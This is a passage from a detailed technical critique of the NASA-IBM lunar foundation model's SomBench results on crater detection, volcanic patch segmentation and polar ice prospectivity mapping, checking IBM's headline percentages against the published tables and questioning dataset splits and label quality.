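If the box is 3 pixels too far to the right, the IoU falls to 0.70. A rule that requires an IoU of at least 0.75 would count the first box as a match but not this one.

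Average precision (AP) combines the share of craters the model finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. In an invented example, an image has four labelled craters and the model proposes five boxes, listed from most to least confident. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes down to that point that are correct.

| Box | Match at IoU 0.50? | Precision so far | Match at IoU 0.75? | Precision so far |
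|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.00 | No | 0.50 |
| 3 | No | 0.67 | No | 0.33 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.75 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 5 | No | 0.60 | No | 0.40 |

The AP is the sum of the precision at each match, divided by the number of labelled craters. A crater the model never finds adds zero to the sum.

AP@50 = (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.69

AP@75 = (1.00 + 0.50 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.38

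The same five boxes score much lower under the stricter rule. Scoring software smooths the calculation slightly, but the principle is the same.

The main score in both tests, mean average precision (mAP), is the average of AP at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The highest thresholds are hard to meet for small objects. A centred box that is 10% too narrow and 10% too short has an IoU of 0.81, so it fails at three of the ten. At 0.95, the width of a 17-pixel crater must be correct to within half a pixel. A model with an mAP of 0.25 can therefore find more than a quarter of the craters.

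### Results at 100 m per pixel

The team took 1,000 WAC tiles from the zones it had kept out of pretraining and used 800 for fine-tuning, 100 for validation and 100 for the test. The test tiles contain 11,384 labelled craters. In a second version of the experiment, the models had only half of the fine-tuning tiles. Fraccaro and colleagues report these averages over five seeds:

| Model | mAP, half the data | mAP, all the data | AP@75, half the data | AP@75, all the data |
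|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NASA-IBM LFM, full fine-tuning | 0.2541 | 0.2537 | 0.2213 | 0.2174 |
| NASA-IBM LFM, LoRA | 0.2539 | 0.2581 | 0.2214 | 0.2263 |
| NASA-IBM LFM, frozen encoder | 0.1617 | 0.1871 | 0.1081 | 0.1317 |
| NASA-IBM LFM, random start | 0.2197 | 0.2289 | 0.1781 | 0.1893 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.2313 | 0.2420 | 0.1862 | 0.2028 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.2303 | 0.2396 | 0.1829 | 0.2014 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.2266 | 0.2308 | 0.1840 | 0.1890 |
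| DaViT-B | 0.2250 | 0.2347 | 0.1781 | 0.1912 |
| ViT-B MAE | 0.2167 | 0.2259 | 0.1670 | 0.1785 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1993 | 0.2148 | 0.1572 | 0.1762 |
| ResNet-50, random start | 0.1873 | 0.2077 | 0.1472 | 0.1698 |

With full fine-tuning or LoRA, the pretrained LFM leads in every column. On half the data, its mAP is 0.023 higher than SwinV2-B's. Each model's spread across seeds is less than 0.003, so chance differences in fine-tuning are very unlikely to explain the lead.

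The architecture doesn't explain it either, because a copy of the LFM that started from random weights did worse than SwinV2-B and three other ImageNet models. On half the data, the pretrained LFM's mAP was about 16% higher than this copy's, although the team also used different learning rates for the two.

The frozen encoder did worst, behind even a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. Lunar pretraining gave the model a good starting point for finding craters, but the encoder still needed fine-tuning. The team did not test frozen versions of the ImageNet models, so it is unclear whether they would have done better.

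Doubling the fine-tuning data helped SwinV2-B but made almost no difference to the fully fine-tuned LFM. This supports the claim that the LFM needs fewer labels. However, even half the data contains about 46,000 labelled craters, far more than are available for most lunar tasks. A test with 10 or 20 tiles would show more about how well the model performs when labels are scarce.

Fraccaro and colleagues do not say how they split the 1,000 tiles between fine-tuning and testing. The held-out zones cover about a tenth of the Moon, and the combined area of 800 tiles is more than half of that. If they split the tiles at random, roughly 40% of the ground in a typical test tile would also appear in a fine-tuning tile. Every model would have had the same advantage, so the overlap would be more likely to inflate the scores than to change the ranking.

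The team also chose only images with favourable lighting, at incidence angles between 60° and 80°, so the scores do not measure how well the model finds craters near noon. Fraccaro and colleagues do not break the scores down by crater size either, a breakdown scientists would need to date terrain.

### Where "nearly 19%" comes from

IBM says the model beats SwinV2-B at this scale "by nearly 19% using just half the training data". Neither IBM nor IBM Research names the measure, but the figure matches AP@75 with both models trained on half the data:

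(0.2213 − 0.1862) ÷ 0.1862 = 18.9%

The LFM's lead over SwinV2-B is much smaller when SwinV2-B has all the data, and it depends on the measure. Readers could easily mistake IBM's sentence for a description of that comparison.

| Comparison with SwinV2-B | AP@50 | mAP | AP@75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both on half the data | +4.3% | +9.9% | +18.9% |
| LFM on half, SwinV2-B on all | +1.3% | +5.0% | +9.1% |
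| Both on all the data, LFM with full fine-tuning | +2.3% | +4.8% | +7.2% |
| Both on all the data, LFM with LoRA | +2.7% | +6.7% | +11.6% |

IBM's figure is the largest in the table. On mAP, the measure Fraccaro and colleagues discuss first, the LFM's lead with half the data is about 10%. The LFM trained on half the tiles also scores 5% higher on mAP than SwinV2-B trained on all of them, which better supports the claim about training data.

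The LFM's lead over SwinV2-B grows as the IoU threshold rises, which suggests that its advantage comes more from placing and sizing boxes accurately than from finding craters that SwinV2-B misses. More accurate boxes help in measuring crater diameters. For a survey that only needs to find craters, the 4% lead on AP@50 is more relevant.

### Results at 1 m per pixel

For the finer test, annotators used 3 m elevation models as a guide to mark craters as circles on NAC images of six of the sites that the camera has photographed repeatedly. The table gives the mAP and its spread across random seeds for most of the models tested.

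| Model | mAP | Seed spread |
|---|---:|---:|
| SwinV2-B | 0.1552 | 0.0086 |
| NASA-IBM LFM, LoRA | 0.1543 | 0.0098 |
| DaViT-B | 0.1501 | 0.0096 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.1464 | 0.0060 |
| NASA-IBM LFM, full fine-tuning | 0.1460 | 0.0264 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1411 | 0.0036 |
| NASA-IBM LFM, frozen encoder | 0.1295 | 0.0038 |
| NASA-IBM LFM, random start | 0.1274 | 0.0151 |
| ViT-B MAE | 0.1236 | 0.0119 |

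The scores of SwinV2-B and the LFM with LoRA differ by 0.0009, about a tenth of either model's spread across random seeds, so the test cannot show which is better. IBM's description of the result as "comparable accuracy" is fair. Pretraining on lunar data probably helped the LFM here too, since it scored about 21% higher with LoRA than when trained from random weights, but pretraining on everyday photographs helped SwinV2-B just as much.

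Full fine-tuning was unreliable at this scale. A fully fine-tuned run one standard deviation below average would have scored lower than the average run from random initialization, so LoRA is the safer choice for adapting the model to metre-scale craters.

IBM's claim of lower fine-tuning costs is harder to check. LoRA trains far fewer weights, but Fraccaro and colleagues don't report fine-tuning times or memory use for either model, and SwinV2-B could also be fine-tuned with LoRA. The test also doesn't support IBM's statement that researchers can "classify" craters at this scale, because the labels have only one class, crater.

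All the models scored much lower than on the WAC images. Fraccaro and colleagues suggest this is because the craters are more crowded and less clearly defined, and because some sites have blurry images at 5 m per pixel. Many of the craters are also very small. If a crater is 8 pixels wide, a box of the right size that is 2 pixels too far to one side has an IoU of only 0.60.

### Two descriptions of the 1 m dataset

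The two technical papers describe the metre-scale dataset differently.

| | Fraccaro and colleagues | Patil and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Image patches | 766 | 408 |
| Training, validation and test patches | 645, 59 and 62 | 289, 56 and 63 |
| Marked craters | 97,104 | 57,611 |
| Study areas per site | 4–6 | 5–9 |
| Width of a study area | 1,024 pixels | 1,024 m |

Yet both papers report the same scores for ResNet-50 and SwinV2-B, including the spread across seeds. The scores almost certainly come from the same runs, so at least one of the descriptions doesn't match the data used. The descriptions differ mostly in the training set.

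The width of the study areas might explain part of the difference in patch counts. At 5 m per pixel, an area 1,024 pixels wide is about 5 km across and would yield many more patches than one 1,024 m wide. The team may also have revised the dataset between the two papers. It would help to count the patches in the downloaded dataset before comparing a new score with the published ones.

Patil and colleagues report that annotators marked every visible crater in some patches but only those at least 10 m across in others. In the second group, a model that correctly found an 8 m crater would lose points unless the scoring program ignored detections under 10 m. Patil and colleagues advise users to allow for this, but Fraccaro and colleagues do not mention doing so.

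### Whether the model had already seen the 1 m test sites

The coarser test used terrain that was not in the pretraining data. It is less clear whether this is also true of the metre-scale test, because its six sites are among the ten photometry sites that supplied many of the NAC images for pretraining.

Patil and colleagues say that benchmark tiles drawn from the pretraining collection come from its held-out part. But they describe the hand-labelled patches as a separate set made from NAC images, so this may not apply to those patches. According to both papers, the team kept the study areas used for fine-tuning apart from those used for testing. This prevents a model from being tested on craters whose labels it was trained on, but its encoder could still have been pretrained on unlabelled images of the same ground.

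Some of the six sites were almost certainly in the pretraining data. They are far enough apart to lie in six different map zones, and the team assigned zones to groups at random, aiming to put 80% in training, so the chance that all six were left out of training was less than 1 in 10,000. The test patches could come only from sites that were left out, but neither paper establishes this. An outside researcher could check, because SomBench's public catalogue lists the group and coordinates of every tile.

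Any overlap would favour the LFM, since SwinV2-B's pretraining used no lunar images. The LFM only tied with SwinV2-B, so with or without an overlap, the test gives no evidence that the LFM is better at this scale.

### How reliable the labels are

Missing labels can make a good detector look worse than it is. In the invented example with five boxes, suppose the third box surrounds a real crater that the annotator left out. Adding the label would raise AP@50 from 0.69 to 0.80 without any change to the model.

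This is a particular problem near the lower size limit of the Robbins catalogue. A crater 1 km across is 10 pixels wide in a WAC image, large enough for a detector to find. If the team used the public download, a crater of 1,020 m has a label and one of 980 m doesn't. A model can learn roughly where the cut-off lies, but it will still lose points for detecting craters just below it. Some craters above the cut-off may also lack labels, because the catalogue may be incomplete even at 1.7 km, the median diameter of the labelled craters.

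The test therefore measures how well a model reproduces an existing catalogue, while NASA wants maps of the smaller craters missing from that catalogue. The metre-scale test is closer to that goal, but it covers only six sites, none of them near the poles.

People also disagree about what counts as a crater. For *The variability of crater identification among expert and community crater analysts* (2014), Robbins, Antonenko and colleagues gave the same two images to eight researchers with six to fifty years of experience. One was a NAC image of the Apollo 15 landing site, and the other a WAC image that included lava plain and highlands. The researchers worked separately, using their own methods. Their instructions began, "If you would normally identify this feature as a crater, then do so".

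Their counts differed from the average by up to about 45%. The table shows the typical spread, measured as the standard deviation divided by the average count.

| Image | Craters counted | Spread among experts |
|---|---|---:|
| WAC, lava plain | About 10 pixels wide | 13% |
| NAC, lava plain | At least 18 pixels wide | 21% |
| NAC, lava plain | At least 100 pixels wide | 32% |
| WAC, highlands | 5 to 100 pixels wide | 35–40% |

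Worn craters caused much of the disagreement. One expert left out heavily worn craters and had some of the lowest counts, while another found 64% more highland craters at least 10 pixels wide than the next-highest counter. Several experts said elevation data would have helped in the highlands.

On the NAC image, the experts produced 11 sets of markings because some repeated the task with different software. They marked 1,375 features in all, but only 450, about a third, were in every set. Another 486 were in fewer than five sets. A detector could match one expert on many of these doubtful features and score lower against another expert's markings.

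Robbins and colleagues cite an earlier test with closer agreement, in which two experienced researchers using the same technique on the same NAC image differed by only 2% overall. They recommend having many people mark the same area and keeping the craters on which those people agree. For the metre-scale dataset, annotators went over each study area twice and the team merged the results. This should catch more craters, but it seems to keep features marked in only one pass, which are the most open to dispute.

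The Robbins catalogue has a single author, so a model trained on it will partly learn his judgement of which worn craters to include. Robbins says the catalogue is meant to be accurate in the aggregate and suggests that anyone studying only a few craters might do better to remap them. AP instead depends on the position and size of each crater.

These problems affect every model in the test, so they do not undermine the LFM's lead at 100 m per pixel, but they make it hard to know how much the models could still improve. One way to find out would be to have a second expert mark the 100 test tiles and then score that person's boxes against the Robbins labels. If the expert scored only a little higher than the LFM, improving the labels would be more useful than improving the model.

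### Specialised detectors and machine-made catalogues

These tests compare the LFM only with general vision models, but researchers have also built detectors specifically for craters. Fraccaro and colleagues cite two, YOLOLens, which sharpens images to bring out small craters, and a network that works on elevation maps, but they did not run either. *Vision-Language Model for Accurate Crater Detection* (2026) lists several more, including one designed for small craters and tested on Mars. Even if the LFM is the best model in the comparison, a specialized detector may be better at finding craters.

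Specialised detectors have already mapped much of the Moon:

| Catalogue | Craters | Smallest size |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chen Yang's team, 2020 | More than 109,000 new ones | Not comparable |
| *An improved global catalog of lunar impact craters* | About 1.32 million | 1 km |
| LU5M812TGT, 2024 | About 5 million | 0.4 km |

Yang's team at Jilin University used data from Chinese orbiters and covered the low and middle latitudes, according to Live Science's *Moon has way (way) more craters than we thought*. *An improved global catalog of lunar impact craters* describes a detector that uses elevation maps and adds the three-dimensional shape of each crater. In *LU5M812TGT*, La Grassa, Martellato and colleagues (2024) increased the resolution of the images before searching them. If most of their additional detections are real, a WAC tile contains several visible craters for every one labeled in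 the coarser SomBench test.

These projects cannot be ranked against the LFM from their published figures. For example, the elevation-based detector has a detection rate of about 85%, but a detection rate does not count false alarms. In the invented example, the model found three of the four craters, a rate of 75%, and two more wrong boxes would not have changed that rate.

A direct comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers could run YOLOLens on the 100 WAC test tiles, or cut the same areas out of LU5M812TGT, and count the matches with the Robbins labels. They would first have to check whether either had used labels from those areas in training. Robbins and Hoover (2026) compared several machine-made catalogues in *A Comparison of Lunar AI-based Crater Databases Using Uniform Criteria*, and their criteria would be a good starting point.

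The elevation-based catalogue also suggests a test that would suit the LFM better, in which the model uses elevations alongside photographs. SomBench includes an elevation map with each of the 1,000 WAC tiles, but the crater tests apparently used only the photographs. Elevations should help most with worn highland craters and craters photographed near noon.

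## Volcanic patches tested against hand-drawn outlines

In SomBench's volcanic test, a model has to outline irregular mare patches (IMPs) in metre-scale photographs. The NASA-IBM LFM roughly ties with the best ImageNet models on a test set of only ten tiles.

### What the patches look like

The lava of the Moon's dark plains rose through cracks in the crust. Braden, Stopar and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence for basaltic volcanism on the Moon*, put most of this activity between 3.9 and 3.1 billion years ago. The youngest lava sample dated by then was 2.9 billion years old, though the way some flows overlap suggested eruptions as recent as a billion years ago.

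The best-known patch is Ina, a D-shaped hollow about 2 by 3 km. Ewen Whitaker spotted it in photographs from Apollo 15. A Lunar Orbiter spacecraft had photographed it earlier, but flaws from the film processing partly hid it. Inside Ina, rounded mounds rise from a rough, blocky floor. The hollow lies at the summit of a low volcano about 22 km wide and 320 m high.

Ina is larger than most patches. *Lunar Irregular Mare Patches (IMPs)*, by Qiao, Head and colleagues, lists 91 patches, about half of them less than 200 m long. Only the five largest, which are 2 to 5 km long, have mounds like Ina's. The others consist of rough, bright pits.

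### Young lava or old foam

The case for recent eruptions rests mainly on crater counts. If impacts arrive at a steady rate,

age = craters per square kilometre ÷ craters formed per square kilometre per year

In LROC's *New Evidence For Young Lunar Volcanism!*, the camera team concluded that the patches probably formed within the last 100 million years, based on their sharp forms and general lack of craters more than 20 m wide. Braden and colleagues dated Sosigenes, the largest patch, at 18 ± 1 million years old. Anderson, Bierhaus and colleagues cite an age of 33 ± 2 million years for Ina.

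*Low crater frequencies and low model ages in lunar maria* (2018) reported similar results from a recount, with ages of 22 ± 1 million years for Sosigenes and 46 ± 5 million for a patch called Nubium, although the Nubium count covered only 0.7 square kilometres. The two sides therefore disagree less about the number of craters than about what a low number means. The recount also included wrinkle ridges, where a lava plain has buckled. On one ridge, 10 m craters were four times as common in one part as in another, so low counts can occur where there is no fresh lava.

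Supporters of a young age also point to the patches' steep edges and fresh-looking surfaces, which small impacts should soften and darken over time. In *Young Lunar Volcanism*, Stopar, Robinson and colleagues interpreted the patches as drained lava ponds and as flows that swelled from within. They also noted that the patches seem to be more common in a thorium-rich part of the near side. Thorium is radioactive, and the heat from its decay could have kept rock there molten for longer.

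Qiao and colleagues argue that the patches are old. Of the 69 patches in or next to dated lava, 60 are in lava between 3.0 and 3.73 billion years old. Many also lie at or near ancient volcanic vents. They propose that magma rose slowly near the end of an eruption and formed a lava lake with a rough crust. Gas then turned the magma under the crust into a foam that was up to 95% bubbles. As the crack below closed, it squeezed the foam out through the crust to form the mounds. The smaller patches formed where foamy lava spread across the plains and later impacts collapsed it, exposing fresh rock.

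On this view, small craters form and survive poorly in such porous rock, so crater counts make the patches look far too young. The effect would have to be large, because a patch 3.3 billion years old that looked 33 million years old would show only about 1% of the craters expected for its age. Later impacts wear away small craters on any old surface, which would account for part of the shortfall. Qiao and colleagues call for laboratory and computer experiments on impacts into porous ground.

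Both explanations have gaps. The age of the surrounding lava is only an upper limit on a patch's age, because new lava can erupt through old. But if the patches are young, it is odd that so many are at vents that were active three billion years ago. Under the foam explanation, patches should be common if foam often forms at the end of an eruption, yet Qiao and colleagues found them in only 17 of 482 dated areas of lava and on the summits of only five of more than 300 small volcanoes.

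No mission has returned rock from a patch. Samples from elsewhere show that lunar volcanism lasted longer than samples collected earlier had suggested. In 2020, China's Chang'e-5 mission brought back lava about 2 billion years old. In 2024, Chinese researchers reported that three glass beads from the same mission were volcanic and about 120 million years old. The beads make late eruptions more plausible, but their source is unknown, so they do not settle the age of Ina.

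A planned mission could determine Ina's age by dating its rocks directly. In 2023 NASA selected DIMPLE, a $50 million set of instruments for a lander and rover, to do this, according to the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI, 2023), which leads the project. The method uses the slow decay of rubidium-87 into strontium-87. About 5% of the rubidium-87 in a rock decays in 3.5 billion years, compared with about 0.05% in 33 million years, so even a rough measurement should distinguish between the two ages.

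Fausch, Anderson and colleagues consider crater counts and surface shapes too ambiguous to settle the question on their own (*In situ Rb–Sr geochronology and geochemistry to constrain lunar volcanism*, 2026). Their team includes Sarah Braden, who argued for young lava, and James Head, who argued for old foam. In March 2026 they were still commissioning an engineering version of the dating instrument.

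### Where the outlines came from

The labels in the SomBench test started as 2,623 polygons from a catalogue by Hargitai and Brož (2024), *Clusters of Irregular Patches on the Moon*. This is far more than the 91 patches Qiao and colleagues listed, probably because many polygons mark separate pieces within a cluster. Fraccaro and colleagues paired the polygons with NAC photographs, shifted some polygons by hand where the photographs were out of place, and dropped about 100 that were too large for a tile.

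The result was 130 tiles, each 256 m across, with 100 for training, 20 for validation and 10 for testing. Patil and colleagues describe them as manually labelled. Neither technical paper says how the mappers decided where a patch ends, how the team got from about 2,500 remaining polygons to 130 tiles, or whether the test tiles show different patches from the training tiles. If both groups include tiles from the same cluster, the test would be easier than it looks.

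Where the mappers draw the edge affects the score, because many patches fade gradually into the surrounding ground. The main measure is intersection over union (IoU), calculated here for outlines instead of boxes. Suppose a patch is a square 100 m wide and a model draws its edge 10 m further out on every side. The IoU is then

100² ÷ 120² = 0.69

Position errors can lower the IoU even more. If the model draws the square perfectly but the label is 30 m too far to one side, the IoU falls to 0.54. Any such error that the team missed could substantially lower every model's score.

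The size limit also excludes complete views of the most-studied patches. Ina is about 11 tiles long, so no single tile can show its mounds, floor and outer edge together.

### The scores

The models received only the photograph and had to mark each pixel as patch or background. Fraccaro and colleagues report these averages over five random seeds:

| Model | IoU | Seed spread |
|---|---:|---:|
| NASA-IBM LFM, frozen encoder | 0.5709 | 0.0114 |
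| NASA-IBM LFM, full fine-tuning | 0.5693 | 0.0114 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.5687 | 0.0181 |
| DaViT-B | 0.5623 | 0.0055 |
| NASA-IBM LFM, LoRA | 0.5593 | 0.0137 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.5555 | 0.0159 |
| ViT-B MAE | 0.5541 | 0.0369 |
| SegFormer | 0.5475 | 0.0099 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.5374 | 0.0197 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 0.5154 | 0.0180 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.4731 | 0.0114 |
| ResNet-50, random start | 0.3496 | 0.0323 |
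| NASA-IBM LFM, random start | 0.3142 | 0.0746 |

SegFormer and DeepLabV3+ are designed for outlining objects, but neither beat the best general models. For predicted and labelled areas of the same size, an IoU of 0.571 means that about 73% of each overlaps the other.

IBM's claim of a 3% advantage matches the gap between the LFM's best version and SwinV2-B:

(0.5709 − 0.5555) ÷ 0.5555 = 2.8%

The difference in IoU is 0.0154, slightly less than SwinV2-B's spread across seeds. Averaging over five seeds reduces the uncertainty, but the lead is still less than two standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

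The LFM's lead also depends on the competitor. ConvNeXtV2-B scores within 0.0022 (0.4%) of the LFM's best result, a gap about an eighth the size of the spread in ConvNeXtV2-B's scores across random seeds. Fraccaro and colleagues describe the top models as comparable. IBM Research also claims comparable accuracy, "at lower cost", but the technical papers give no fine-tuning costs for this test. IBM's article says the team fine-tuned the model with LoRA, but the LoRA version beat SwinV2-B by only 0.7%. The 3% lead comes from the version with a frozen encoder.

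Fraccaro and colleagues also compared a few of the outlines by eye. The LFM tended to mark slightly larger areas than the other models. In one image it captured parts of a patch that the others missed, but marking larger areas could also produce more false detections. An outline that is too large could make a patch look older than it is by including older ground with more craters.

### What pretraining and freezing contributed

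The pretrained LFM scored about 0.57, while the copy that started from random weights scored 0.31. The copy's scores varied widely across random seeds, but the gap is more than three times that spread, so it is good evidence that pretraining helps when there are only 100 labelled tiles. The two versions used different learning rates, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

ConvNeXtV2-B, which was pretrained on everyday photographs, did about as well as the LFM, so the gap does not show that the pretraining had to use lunar data. Either kind of pretraining seems to supply general information about edges and textures that a model cannot learn from 100 tiles.

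Freezing the encoder hurt the LFM badly on craters but not on volcanic patches. The encoder has about 85 million weights, and training went through the same 100 tiles 600 times, so a model with every weight free to change could adapt to quirks of those images. Freezing limits this, and Fraccaro and colleagues suggest that it helped. However, the frozen version led the fully fine-tuned one by only 0.0016, so it is safer to conclude that freezing saved computation and did no harm.

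### How little ground the test covers

The ten test tiles cover

10 × 0.256² = 0.66 square kilometres

or about a ninth of a 2 by 3 km rectangle around Ina. A single tile can therefore change the ranking. If the final score were a simple average over the tiles, an improvement of 0.15 on one of them would be enough to produce the LFM's whole lead over SwinV2-B. If the program instead pools all the pixels, a tile with a large patch counts for even more.

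More labelled tiles would be the most useful improvement. Qiao and colleagues found that 28 of their 91 patches already had detailed terrain models made from NAC images. Those images line up with the terrain, so using them would avoid most position errors. Adding the elevations as an input could also help a model recognise mounds and pits. Researchers would have to check which of these patches were in the LFM's pretraining data, since that data included images matched to terrain models.

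The test also starts from places where people have already found patches. Searching for new ones is harder, because nearly all the ground would contain none. The lava plains cover about a sixth of the Moon, or nearly 100 million tiles of this size, so a model that marked a false patch in one in a thousand tiles would produce nearly 100,000 false alarms. To judge how useful the LFM would be in such a search, researchers would need to test it on many tiles of ordinary lava, including rough ground and small fresh craters that resemble patches.

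### The untested use on ancient lava

IBM Research also presents the model as a way to study ancient lava flows, but none of the four released tests involves mapping old flows or estimating their ages. The volcanic test covers only small features, which may be among the youngest lava on the Moon.

A test on ancient lava would need outlines of separate flows or areas of lava, preferably with ages. These could come from the free map files announced in LROC's *'Shaping' Lunar Science with Vector Data*, which include areas of mare lava grouped by age. Researchers could also use the USGS geological map in SomBench, but its boundaries are coarse and they would have to remove it from the model's inputs.

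The inputs would also have to change. A black-and-white photograph 256 m wide would rarely show the boundary between two flows, and neighbouring flows can look alike even where their composition differs. The much wider WAC tiles would work better, especially with the titanium and mineral maps as separate image layers, though the LFM would have to learn to use those layers during fine-tuning. One area of lava can extend across several map zones, so researchers should assign each whole area to either training or testing to keep the test fair.

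A model that estimated the ages of lava would need a further check. Most mapped lava has been dated by counting craters, so a model that matched those ages would only be reproducing an earlier estimate. Laboratory dates from returned samples are more direct, but they come from too few landing sites to train a model. Researchers could instead leave those sites out of training and compare the model's estimates with the laboratory dates.

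## Ice mapping tested against a computed map

The NASA-IBM LFM beats every general vision model in SomBench's polar test, in which a model has to reproduce a map of ice prospectivity. Each pixel of the map has a score from 0 to 1 for how favourable the place is for ice near the surface. The scores come from a formula that combines eight maps of terrain, shadow and temperature, not from measurements. The models receive the same eight maps as input.

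### A map made for a rover

Coyan, Siegler and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Prospectivity modeling of the NASA VIPER landing site at Mons Mouton* to help choose which places a planned NASA rover should visit. The rover, VIPER (Volatiles Investigating Polar Exploration Rover), will look for ice near the Moon's south pole. The map shows where ice is most likely in the top metre of soil, assuming plausible links between ice and each input.

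Geologists make similar maps on Earth to decide where to drill or mine. The USGS, where Coyan works, describes this one as the first mineral prospectivity map of another world. The team used fuzzy logic, a way of writing expert judgement as a formula, because data on the lunar poles are scarce. High-scoring areas near the landing site include the bases of the Jaci, Masina and Dawa craters and several clusters of smaller hollows.

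The published map uses colours to divide the scores into four classes, which a caption reproduced by Cowing (2025) in *Astrochemistry* lists as highly prospective, favourable, permissive and nonprospective. Mission planners also have other maps of the area. USGS's *VIPER site analysis* (2025) describes a set based on data from cameras, radar, laser height measurements and spectrometers. Some of these maps are for choosing scientific targets, and others are for landing and driving safely.

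The map in SomBench covers much more ground than the landing site, extending 10° of latitude from each pole in pixels 240 m wide. It is probably a new map, because Patil and colleagues say only that the data are derived from Coyan's workflow, and Engadget reported that NASA and IBM made the map themselves using a published method. Fraccaro and colleagues, however, describe it as the published map. Neither technical paper explains how the team extended a method designed for one region to both poles, or whether anyone checked that the same expert choices suit both.

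### How the formula scores a pixel

Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, so a place can be "cold enough for ice" to a degree of 0.8. Rongier and Pankratius used this method to map favourable areas on Mars. They used membership functions to convert each measurement into a value between 0 and 1, then combined the values with a second formula.

Here is an invented example for one pixel on a shaded crater floor. Suppose experts decide that a maximum temperature of 100 K (−173 °C) or less is fully favourable, that 200 K or more is fully unfavourable, and that the value falls in a straight line between them. If the pixel's maximum temperature is 120 K, its membership value is

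(200 − 120) ÷ (200 − 100) = 0.8

The other layers get values in the same way, each with its own curve.

| Layer | What it describes | Invented value |
|---|---|---:|
| Ice-stability depth | How far down ice could survive | 0.8 |
| Maximum temperature | The hottest the surface gets | 0.8 |
| Permanent shadow | Whether sunlight ever reaches the ground | 0.9 |
| Slope | Steepness, which affects sunlight and the movement of soil | 0.7 |
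| Curvature | Whether the ground is hollow or humped | 0.6 |
| Aspect | The direction the slope faces | 0.6 |
| Distance to permanent shadow | How near the closest shadowed ground is | 0.9 |
| Density of permanent shadow | How much of the surrounding area is in permanent shadow | 0.5 |

The last two layers allow for a possible halo of ice around shadowed ground, where impacts or other processes may have moved material outwards.

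One common way to combine such values in mineral exploration is the fuzzy gamma operator. It uses a product P, which is small if any of the values is small, and a fuzzy sum S, which is large if any of them is large:

P = m₁ × m₂ × … × m₈

S = 1 − (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × … × (1 − m₈)

score = S^γ × P^(1 − γ)

Here m₁ to m₈ are the eight values, and γ sets the balance between the product and the sum. In the example P is 0.065 and S is almost exactly 1. With γ at 0.9, the score is

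1^0.9 × 0.065^0.1 = 0.76

A stricter formula, which takes the lowest of the eight values, would give the same pixel a score of 0.50. The experts' choice of formula can therefore matter as much as the data. If the ice-stability depth were much less favourable, with a value of 0.1, the gamma score would fall to 0.62 and the strict score to 0.10.

The eight layers overlap a good deal in content. Slope, aspect, curvature and the shadow map all come from elevations, and the two halo layers come from the shadow map. The temperature and ice-stability layers come from a thermal model calibrated to Diviner's measurements. None of the eight is a measurement of ice or hydrogen.

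Ice-stability depth in particular depends on several modelling choices. *The seismic signature of lunar ice* describes a model of this type for Mons Mouton. The model tracks the radiation exchanged between patches of terrain and simulates heat flow through 100 layers of soil in the top 1.5 m beneath each patch. Modellers must also choose a temperature limit for stable ice. According to *Exploring the lunar water cycle*, the most popular definition counts ice as stable if it would lose no more than 1 mm to vapour in a billion years, which requires a temperature below about 101 K. That loss rate is arbitrary, and researchers often use a limit of 110 K instead.

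### The scores

The team cut the polar maps into patches of 256 × 256 pixels, each 61 km wide, and used 108 for training and 25 for testing. For validation, Fraccaro and colleagues list 23 patches and Patil and colleagues list 24. Patil and colleagues also give a total of 162 patches, five more than their three sets contain. Two grids of 9 × 9 patches, one for each pole, would make 162, and some corner patches would lie outside the mapped circle. That may explain the missing patches, though neither technical paper describes the layout.

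The models had to predict the prospectivity score of every pixel. The main measure is root mean squared error:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted score − map score)²)

The RMSE squares each error before averaging, which gives large errors more weight. For three pixels with errors of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05, the RMSE is 0.030, while the mean absolute error (MAE), a plain average, is 0.023. The table also gives R², the share of the variation in the map that a model reproduces. Fraccaro and colleagues report all the results as averages over five random seeds.

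| Model | RMSE | Seed spread | MAE | R² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NASA-IBM LFM, full fine-tuning | 0.0293 | 0.0013 | 0.0197 | 0.988 |
| NASA-IBM LFM, LoRA | 0.0330 | 0.0005 | 0.0224 | 0.985 |
| NASA-IBM LFM, frozen encoder | 0.0357 | 0.0007 | 0.0246 | 0.983 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.0377 | 0.0004 | 0.0256 | 0.981 |
| NASA-IBM LFM, random start | 0.0397 | 0.0004 | 0.0271 | 0.979 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.0439 | 0.0008 | 0.0298 | 0.974 |
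| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0442 | 0.0008 | 0.0301 | 0.974 |
| DaViT-B | 0.0469 | 0.0007 | 0.0321 | 0.970 |
| ResNet-50, random start | 0.0695 | 0.0007 | 0.0495 | 0.935 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.0788 | 0.0004 | 0.0568 | 0.916 |
| ViT-B MAE | 0.0917 | 0.0009 | 0.0674 | 0.887 |

All three pretrained versions of the LFM beat all the other models. The best version leads SwinV2-B by 0.0084, more than six times its spread across random seeds, so chance differences in fine-tuning are very unlikely to explain that lead.

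IBM's figure of 22% comes from the RMSE column:

(0.0377 − 0.0293) ÷ 0.0377 = 22.3%

The same calculation with MAE gives 23.0%. This is probably the source of the "up to 23%" at the top of IBM's announcement and of the 23% that Engadget reported for ice. The figure applies only to full fine-tuning, and the advantage over SwinV2-B is 12% with LoRA and 5% with a frozen encoder.

IBM describes the result as less error in identifying areas with high potential for ice, but the test averages the error over all the ground in the patches, including places with almost no potential. A model could have a low average error and still do badly on the small areas a mission would want to visit. Scoring only the pixels in the top class would test IBM's description directly.

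The lead is also small in absolute terms, as the two models' typical errors differ by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the invented example, using a different combining formula changed one pixel's score by 0.26, about thirty times as much.

### Pretraining and the handling of many maps

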